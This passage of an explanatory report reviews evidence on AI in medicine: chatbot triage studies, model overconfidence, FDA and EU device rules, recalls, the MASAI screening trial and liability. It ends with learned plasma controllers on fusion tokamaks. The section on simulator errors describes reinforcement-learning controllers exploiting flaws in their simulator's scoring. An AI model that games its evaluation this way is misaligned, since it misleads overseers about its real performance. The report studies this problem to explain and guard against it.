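| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group and were worse at naming the condition.

The researchers read a sample of 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out part of what the scenario described. A doctor would have asked for the rest. With incomplete descriptions, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations. The person then had to recognise it, but the models usually offered more than one possibility, many of them wrong, and people often picked the wrong one or forgot the right one. About as much accuracy was lost at this step as when people described the scenario to the model.

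The model's advice could also change with small differences in wording. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, which can kill within hours. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that chatbots "still make terrible doctors", a broader claim than their experiment supports. The participants acted out a scenario instead of describing their own symptoms, and real patients might answer more fully or take more care. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions. But better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, because the models already recognised nearly every condition when given the full scenario.

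When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models playing the same part, the simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60 percent of the time, far more often than the real people did. A chatbot that a company tunes and tests on simulated patients could therefore pass every test and still fail with real people.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published the first independent safety test a month later, according to the hospital system's own account, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). They wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine, and three doctors independently judged how urgent each one was. The researchers then tested each scenario in 16 different circumstances,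 which gave 960 responses.

The chatbot did well on cases of moderate urgency. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it rated 52 percent of true emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65 percent of non-urgent cases as more urgent. Some of the errors could have been fatal, such as advising people with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Ramaswamy says the chatbot handled "textbook emergencies" such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but struggled when the danger was less obvious.

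A chatbot that answered "see a doctor in a day or two" whenever it was unsure would produce much the same pattern, with errors on the mildest and most urgent cases and good results in between. That answer takes a large risk with the patient's life, even though it sounds moderate. Under the threshold rule, if missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, the chatbot should send the person to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 percent. Advising a 24-hour wait implies that the chance is lower than that.

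Mount Sinai also found a fault in the chatbot message that is supposed to direct people considering suicide to a crisis line. It appeared in some lower-risk scenarios but not in some where the person described a specific plan for self-harm.

The 960 responses are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only 60 scenarios, a fraction of which were emergencies. A few hard cases could account for most of the 52 percent. People at home might fare worse, because the doctors who wrote the scenarios included the important facts, which the Oxford participants often left out. But they might also fare better, because in a real conversation a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, and a patient who is getting sicker may write again.

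### What a model's confidence is worth

If a language model reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong, doctors and patients could check another source. Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 12 language models to answer nearly 2,000 medical exam questions and state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o's confidence ratings best separated right answers from wrong ones, but they averaged only about 5 points higher for right answers. The less accurate models tended to be more confident, so a user who compared two models' stated confidence could choose the worse one. Newer models have since replaced most of the 12.

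The size of that gap determines how much a hospital gains by letting a model abstain. In an invented example, a model diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 150 wrong, and the hospital passes the 200 least confident answers to a doctor. If low confidence is a good sign of error, those 200 might contain 100 of the errors, and the remaining 800 answers would have an error rate of 50 ÷ 800, or about 6 percent. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the 200 would contain about 30 errors, and the error rate among the rest would stay at 15 percent, even though the doctor would do the same extra work.

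Models also tend to answer when they should not. Bedi and colleagues (2025) took medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 9 to 38 points across the six models they tested, which suggests the models often recognised a familiar pattern without working out the answer. Machcha and colleagues (2026) found that even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because their tests reward guessing.

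Asking for more information can help more than abstaining, if the model asks at the right time. In MediQ, a test by Li and colleagues (2024), a model starts with part of a patient's history and can question a simulated patient. Models simply told to ask questions did worse than models that answered straight away. When a separate step estimated the model's confidence and allowed an answer only once that confidence was high enough, accuracy rose by just over 20 percent, but it was still lower than when the model had the whole history from the start.

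Nori and colleagues found a similar link between information and accuracy in the journal cases. Language models that ordered more tests generally diagnosed more cases correctly, while weaker models spent less because they never ordered the test that would have settled the diagnosis. MAI-DxO has a simulated doctor argue against the leading diagnosis. Like MediQ's confidence step, this delays the final answer until the model has looked for evidence against it. Neither system has been tested in a trial like Penda's, with real patients and busy clinicians.

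### ECRI's warnings

ECRI, a US non-profit organisation that investigates medical accidents and tests equipment, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It said that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and even invented body parts. In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place a return electrode, which carries current safely away from a patient during surgery, over the shoulder blade. The chatbot incorrectly answered yes, and following that advice could have left the patient with burns. ECRI also ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first on a separate list of patient safety concerns for 2026.

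ECRI's staff rank hazards using expert judgement, weighing accident reports, their own tests and how easily hospitals could prevent each hazard. They don't estimate how many patients chatbots have harmed. The electrode example is still useful because it concerns hospital staff. Most of the experiments described here tested diagnosis, but a nurse or technician may ask a chatbot about equipment, doses or procedures that no benchmark covers.

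### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a company, renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The software asks the patient questions and is supposed to pass doubtful cases to a doctor. It covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes some riskier groups, including opioid painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. The state waived some of its usual rules for the trial.

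Prescription renewal is a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Delay also does harm, since patients who run out of blood pressure tablets may stop taking them. The main danger is that something has changed since the doctor's decision, such as a pregnancy, failing kidneys or a second drug that reacts badly with the first. The software may not have this information unless the patient mentions it, and the Oxford participants often left out facts that were on the page in front of them.

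The company Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Planning treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and agreement with a doctor does not prove that either was right. The pilot has a more relevant check, in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software works alone. If they find no serious errors in those 250, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2 percent, which would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals.

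Doctors could narrow that range by continuing to review a random sample of the renewals the software approves. If they reviewed only the cases it refers to them, they would miss its overconfident errors, because it doesn't flag those cases as uncertain.

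## How AI diagnostic devices are authorised, tested and recalled

In the United States, whether medical software needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends mainly on what data it reads, who acts on its output and how quickly they have to act. A company needs permission to sell software that finds tumours on mammograms, but hundreds of hospitals ran the original Epic sepsis model without permission. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI, which composes text or images, in a regulated way.

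### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most class I devices need no review before sale. For the rest, the type of review depends on the class and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

| Route | Which devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, with a similar device already legally on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the earlier one |
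| De Novo review | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | The benefits outweigh the risks under controls that the FDA sets |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

Well over nine in ten AI devices were authorised through 510(k). The company names an earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, it must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device performs as well. For software that marks possible lung nodules, this often means running it on stored scans with known diagnoses and counting its correct detections and false alarms. This test measures how well the software reads those scans, but not whether it helps doctors make better decisions or patients live longer.

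Comparison with a predicate also allows performance to decline from one device to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each new device may be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before. After five generations, a device could be 10 points less sensitive than the original even though every device passed its comparison. The FDA can prevent this by setting fixed performance requirements for a type of device.

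The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets requirements for a new type of device when it grants a De Novo request. In 2018 it granted one for IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The device correctly detected more than mild disease in about 87 percent of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in about 90 percent of those who did not. The maker of a later device of the same type can use IDx-DR as a predicate, the existing device with which a new one is compared for clearance.

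### Changes after authorisation

A company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified changes in advance. The plan describes each change, how the company will test it and what could go wrong.

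For instance, the maker of a chest X-ray program might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The maker would commit to testing each version on a fixed set of X-rays never used for training, and to releasing it only if it catches at least 92 percent of cases on both the old and new scanners. If a version fails, the previous one stays in use. Teaching the program to find a different disease would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

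The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). These plans are a sensible compromise, but they catch only the faults that the agreed tests can detect. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software, and a fixed test designed without that interaction in mind would have missed it. The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their working life. Finishing that guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

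### Decision support that needs no review

Some software that helps doctors diagnose is not legally a medical device. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
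2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comments first. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of this size.

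The FDA still says that software giving a specific diagnosis or directive fails the third criterion. One change is that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria (FDA, 2026). Its examples include a program that gives a doctor one diagnosis because the alternatives are "highly improbable". The policy may also cover a program that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device.

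This exception is least safe when software is overconfident, because the software's own probability estimates may be the only check on whether the alternatives are improbable. If it shows a single diagnosis whenever it assigns that diagnosis a 95 percent probability, but is right in only 80 percent of those cases, one in five of these unreviewed diagnoses will be wrong. National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide whether an option is the only appropriate one. Requiring a list of diagnoses would not solve the problem, since radiologists who saw a ranked list were the most likely to adopt a language model's wrong first choice.

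The fourth criterion excludes urgent decisions because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says time pressure makes worse. This reasoning is sound, but doctors with plenty of time also follow bad advice, as those in Pakistan did after 20 hours of training. An explanation that doctors can check offers little protection if most of them do not check it.

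The FDA says software that advises patients meets the definition of a device, though under other policies the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a device depends largely on whether the company intends it for diagnosis, and companies usually say they do not.

### Generative AI after the autumn comments

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The agency states on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy.

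The paper grades risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, from providing information to taking action unaided, and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Software that renews prescriptions alone, as in Utah, would be near the top of the scale of independence. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how these grades relate to the three existing device classes, or how much evidence each grade would require.

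Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-stage evaluation for this software. The discussion paper's most original idea is to evaluate the software somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors, because nobody can test every question a user might type. First, benchmarks would test its medical knowledge, safety and communication without patients. The company would then confirm that it works in realistic conditions, for example by running it on past records, running it in a live clinic with its output hidden, or conducting a randomised trial.

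The second stage has to provide most of the evidence. An examination tests medical graduates reasonably well because those who pass usually have other abilities it does not measure, such as noticing when a patient has left something out. Language models can pass the same examination without these abilities. In the Oxford trial, the models named nearly every condition when given a full description but gave little help to the people using them.

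The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It asked how device makers should detect changes to a language model that they license from another company. An update to such a model could suddenly change how a hospital's diagnostic tool behaves. The agency suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their own applications.

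Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* puts the total at more than 500. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants them refined. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's actual risk. Doctors' and hospitals' groups asked the agency to make developers responsible for safety and performance, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

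No rule has changed yet. The FDA has put draft guidance on generative AI on its priority list for the year to September 2027, and the head of its digital health centre, Rick Abramson, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance". Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly also need new legislation. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review, to at least two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that this status does not permit sale.

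### What recalls reveal

Closer monitoring after sale would help only if it reliably detected problems. Most of the existing evidence comes from recalls and from reports of malfunctions and injuries, and both have serious gaps.

In a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records and linked 60 devices to 182 recalls. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Reuters reported that this was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The most common cause of recall was a diagnostic or measurement error.

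Faults that appear so soon were probably there when the FDA authorised the device, so the finding suggests that testing before sale misses too much. But a recall may be a software correction that doesn't require returning the product, as with Waymo's cars, and the number of recalls is a poor measure of how many patients were harmed. The 60 devices averaged three recalls each, so a few products may account for many of the recalls. Listed companies made about half of the devices and had more than nine-tenths of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or they may be more widely used, so that more people can notice a fault. A device may also have no recalls because few people use it, so the absence of a recall is poor evidence that it works.

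The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, double the number through 2022, according to a Reuters count. Five current and former agency scientists said the FDA was struggling to keep up after losing key staff. The health department said it was trying to increase capacity.

### TruDi and LINQ

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It is not a diagnostic device, but the reports about it show how little such records can prove about any AI device.

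TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system now used machine learning. Until then, according to Reuters, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system allegedly misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and one of the lawsuits alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the change.

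Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25. If surgeons used TruDi eight or nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would be unchanged, but there is no public figure for the number of operations. News of the AI or the lawsuits could also have led more people to file reports. It is also unclear whether the AI contributed to the alleged injuries. Acclarent said that machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses, but most of the alleged injuries involved the displayed position of the instrument, which may come from a different part of the system.

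Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device or its AI and any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra is right that the reports do not prove causation, but they do not rule it out either. An increase this large, with strokes among the alleged injuries, is a good reason to examine the system's logs and compare the old and new software on the same cases.

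Medtronic's LINQ is a small heart monitor that a doctor places under the skin. Its AI software removes alerts that it classifies as false. At least 16 reports to the FDA describe missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but none mentions an injury. Medtronic told the agency that user confusion explained some of the incidents.

Medtronic's own tests found that the AI filter for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, removed 74 percent of false alerts and kept 99.3 percent of true ones. At that rate, it would suppress about 70 of every 10,000 true alerts. The sixteen reports could therefore come from a filter that works as described. They could also be a small fraction of the misses, because patients may not know that an alert was suppressed. The reports do not establish whether the AI or the implant's older detection software missed the rhythm.

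### The MASAI breast-screening trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because it counts every participant, whether or not anything goes wrong. Researchers at Lund University ran the largest such trial of diagnostic AI, MASAI, with 105,934 women who attended breast screening in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

In European screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI researchers randomly assigned half of the women to this standard double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, though under the protocol they were supposed to call back the riskiest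 1 percent unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the number of cancers found and the workload in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the main result, the number of interval cancers, in *The Lancet*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening. Either the radiologists missed them or they grew quickly.

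| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Called back for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the program found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and raised false alarms about as often. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, which meets the test but does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

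Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were confined to the milk ducts, a type that often never spreads. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these cases, because if AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group next time.

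The same imbalance flatters the sensitivity figure. Researchers calculate it by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

When the program finds a slow-growing cancer, both numbers rise. If two radiologists miss the same cancer, it is counted in neither, so the standard method looks more sensitive than it was. The value of part of the 7-point improvement therefore depends on whether finding these slow-growing cancers helps patients.

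The MASAI trial is still much better evidence than a test on stored scans. It measured radiologists and software working together, so its results already include the effect of any automation bias. The design also limits the harm from overconfidence, because when the software wrongly gives a scan a low score, one of the two radiologists still reads it. However, the trial used one program in one country and did not measure deaths. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for the program to save.

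### European device rules and the delayed AI Act

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Before software in any of these classes can be sold, a notified body, which is a private organisation designated by a government, must assess the manufacturer's quality system and evidence. After sale, the manufacturer must collect data on how the device performs.

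The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and blood tests could therefore avoid FDA review and still need a certificate in the EU. But the notified bodies that issue these certificates do not generally require a randomised trial, and they publish less about their decisions than the FDA does.

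The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical AI that a notified body must assess. The maker must manage the quality of its training data, keep logs, state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act requires those people to be aware of automation bias. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. For software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which is on a separate list in the Act, they start on 2 December 2027.

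The delay matters less for medicine than for fields with no other safety law, because the device rules remain in force. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, because manufacturers had complained of having to prove similar things twice. That would be reasonable if the Act's duties on training data and oversight were added to the device rules, which currently cover both only in general terms.

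### Who is liable

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and that this caused harm. In *JAMA*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this standard to medical AI. Suppose a program recommends a drug dose well above the usual one. If the doctor follows it and the patient is harmed, the doctor may be liable for departing from normal practice. If the advice was right but the doctor ignored it and gave the usual dose, the doctor is probably not liable. The rule therefore encourages doctors to follow AI only when it agrees with what they would have done anyway. That could change if using AI becomes part of the standard of care.

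Juries may be harder on doctors who ignore an AI's warning. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, 73 percent when AI had flagged the bleed, and 50 percent when AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a personal reason to act on every flag, including false ones.

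Developers have often been able to leave liability with the doctor. In an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death, the company behind a heart-screening program escaped liability because its licence made doctors responsible for the final decision (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). FDA premarket approval also protects a manufacturer from many injury claims under state law, but 510(k) clearance generally does not.

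In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

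The AMA has an obvious interest in this outcome, but part of its argument is strong. A doctor cannot tell that a program used an outdated diagnosis if the screen does not show its inputs, and only the developer can fix the fault. However, a broad legal shield would weaken the doctor's reason to check. The FDA exempts some software from review because a doctor can assess its advice independently. If doctors often cannot do that, as the AMA says, the exemption is too broad, and protecting doctors without narrowing it could leave nobody clearly responsible for the errors of unreviewed software.

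Legislation in Congress is at an early stage. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes the PATIENT AI Act, a draft bill that Senator Bill Cassidy released on 29 October. On liability, the bill would require only a public meeting to recommend how to divide responsibility among doctors, hospitals, insurers and developers. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of 2026.

An EU directive that member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient can therefore claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. The patient must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

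## Learned plasma controllers on the TCV and DIII-D tokamaks

In a tokamak's ring-shaped vessel, hydrogen plasma can reach 100 million degrees or more, and only magnetic fields keep it off the walls. Since 2022, researchers have let neural networks set some of those fields, and some of the heating, on two research tokamaks, TCV in Lausanne, Switzerland, and DIII-D near San Diego, which is the largest operating in North America. The networks have mostly worked, and most of their reported failures happened when conditions on the machine differed from those in training.

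### How a tokamak holds its plasma

Coils wrapped around the ring produce a strong magnetic field that runs the long way round it. An electric current through the plasma, up to 2 million amperes in DIII-D, adds a field that runs the short way. The combined field lines spiral around the ring, and the charged particles follow them. Other magnets, the poloidal field coils, push the plasma into the position and shape the experimenters want. Beams of fast atoms heat the plasma, as do microwaves from devices called gyrotrons.

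A plasma stretched vertically holds its heat better, but it is unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the magnetic forces push it further the same way. In one TCV experiment the drift grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second, so in 5 milliseconds an uncorrected displacement would multiply by

e^(1,400 × 0.005) = e^7 ≈ 1,100

At that rate, a displacement of 0.1 millimetres grows to 11 centimetres, in a vessel about 50 centimetres wide. Even a very focused human operator takes seconds to respond, as the Princeton researcher Andy Rothstein says in SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*. Losing control can cause a disruption, which releases the plasma's energy into the machine.

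Engineers usually divide plasma control among several conventional controllers. A program reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, and feedback rules then adjust the coils according to how far the shape is from its target. At DIII-D the shape controller issues commands 4,000 times a second, and a separate controller for vertical position does so 20,000 times a second. These controllers work well, but engineers have to retune them for each new plasma shape.

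### The DeepMind controller on TCV

Reinforcement learning is another way to design a controller. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts a neural network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues used this method to replace TCV's separate controllers with one network. The team came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and EPFL, the Swiss university that runs TCV.

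Every tenth of a millisecond, the network takes in about 90 measurements of magnetic field, magnetic flux and coil current, and sets the voltages of 19 coils. It has 50 microseconds for the calculation, so it has to be small. A larger network called the critic, used only during training, estimated how much future reward each action would bring.

The reward depended on how closely the simulated plasma matched targets such as its position, current and shape. The designers scored each target from 0 to 1 and combined the scores, giving extra weight to the worst one, so a network could not earn a high reward by holding the current perfectly while the shape drifted. If the plasma reached a forbidden state, the simulation stopped and the network received a large penalty. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once.

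In each experiment on the real machine, a conventional controller first formed the plasma and then handed control to the network. In the basic test, the network controlled the plasma for about 0.9 seconds with an average shape error of 0.75 centimetres, against a goal of 2 centimetres. Other networks produced more difficult shapes, and one kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds. None of the networks needed adjustment after training in simulation.

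### How training exploits errors in the simulator

A controller's high simulated score may be partly due to errors in the simulator. If 100 candidate controllers would all score 50 on the real machine, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount, typically 10 points, the best simulated score will be about 75, because the top-scoring controller is the one with the largest error in its favour. Reinforcement learning compares far more than 100 possibilities, so it is very good at finding such errors. This is a form of overconfidence, because the controller acts as if the simulator's most favourable predictions were true.

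On TCV, a coil's power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for some time if the current changes direction while the requested voltage is too low. A controller that kept currents near zero could do well in a simulator without this fault and then lose the use of a coil in the experiment. Degrave and colleagues therefore penalized currents near zero during training. The resulting network raised the voltage when a current had to change direction, which kept the supplies from getting stuck.

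They called this technique "learned-region avoidance" and also used it for plasma states that the simulator modelled badly. When a simulated plasma entered one of these regions, the network lost reward or the run ended, which trained the network to avoid them. They also chose new values at the start of each simulated run for properties that nobody could measure directly, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, and did not give the network these values. They added measurement noise, delays and voltage errors as well. A controller that does well under all these variations is less likely to depend on a single, possibly wrong set of values.

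These precautions work only for weaknesses the designers know about. Degrave and colleagues write that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a machine-protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock (an automatic cut-off). Bloomfield and Rushby's proposed guard is the same arrangement.

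### Avoiding tearing instabilities at DIII-D

Instabilities can form inside the plasma even when it is held in place. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect to form islands, through which the plasma loses heat. The most troublesome islands form at the q = 2 surface, where a field line closes on itself after two trips the long way round the ring and one the short way. In the conditions planned for ITER, an international tokamak under construction, a tearing instability often leads to a disruption before a controller can suppress it.

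In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to prevent tearing instabilities. The controller sets the total power of the heating beams and the plasma's triangularity, which is how closely its cross-section resembles a D. DIII-D's conventional software converts these settings into commands for eight beams and the magnet coils.

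Physics simulations of tearing are too slow for this kind of training, so the team used a neural network fitted to past DIII-D experiments. From the plasma's current state and a proposed action, the network predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds later, along with a "tearability" score between 0 and 1. The controller's reward depended on a limit, k:

reward = pressure, if tearability is below k

reward = k − tearability, otherwise

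With the tearability limit k set to 0.5 and a pressure of 2 (in physicists' scaled units), the controller earns 2 points at a tearability of 0.49 and −0.01 at 0.51. Because of this drop, the controller learns to put staying under the limit ahead of raising the pressure.

The researchers describe four discharges, or experimental runs, under the controller.

| Discharge | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
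| 193277 | k = 0.2 | Tearing at 5.5 seconds, then a disruption |
| 193280 | k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| 193281 | k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |
| 193282 | Extra microwave heating | Disrupted after a loss of plasma current that the researchers say was not directly related to the AI |

The controller failed at its most cautious setting, which used a low tearability limit. The predictor gave a warning 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller called for less beam power, but the power was already at its permitted minimum. Operators had set this conventional minimum to keep the plasma from dropping out of its high-confinement state, but the controller had not been trained with it. A controller with a low tearability limit cuts power often, so it kept reaching the minimum, where it lost one of its two ways to respond. Designers can reduce this risk by training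 the controller under every limit the machine will apply.

Before the AI took over in that session, all but one discharge had disrupted, so the two stable discharges at higher pressure are encouraging, but two is a very small sample. If we exclude the discharge that lost its plasma current, one of the remaining three failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. Seo and colleagues argue that each discharge counts for more than usual because it contains many control decisions, but decisions made milliseconds apart in the same plasma are not independent tests.

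The researchers also checked the controller on 1,000 plasma states from the DIII-D database. In 98.6 percent of the unstable states, its action lowered the predicted tearability. But the test used the same prediction model as the training, so a controller that exploited the model's errors would have scored just as well. Discharges 193280 and 193281 are better evidence, because the real plasma did not tear in either.

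Changing the electron density readings by 10 percent altered the tearability by about 20 percent on average, so measurement errors could make a plasma that is over the limit appear to be just under it. Seo and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. A handful of discharges lasting a few seconds each do not support the stronger suggestion in the US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) that the model can "understand and control high-level physics in a fusion reactor".

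### Controlling the shape without reconstructing it

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the TCV approach to DIII-D. Most of them work for Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg. Their network reads the magnetic sensors directly and sets 18 coils every 250 microseconds, without first calculating the plasma's shape. This saves time, but the controller no longer produces a shape estimate for engineers to check against other measurements.

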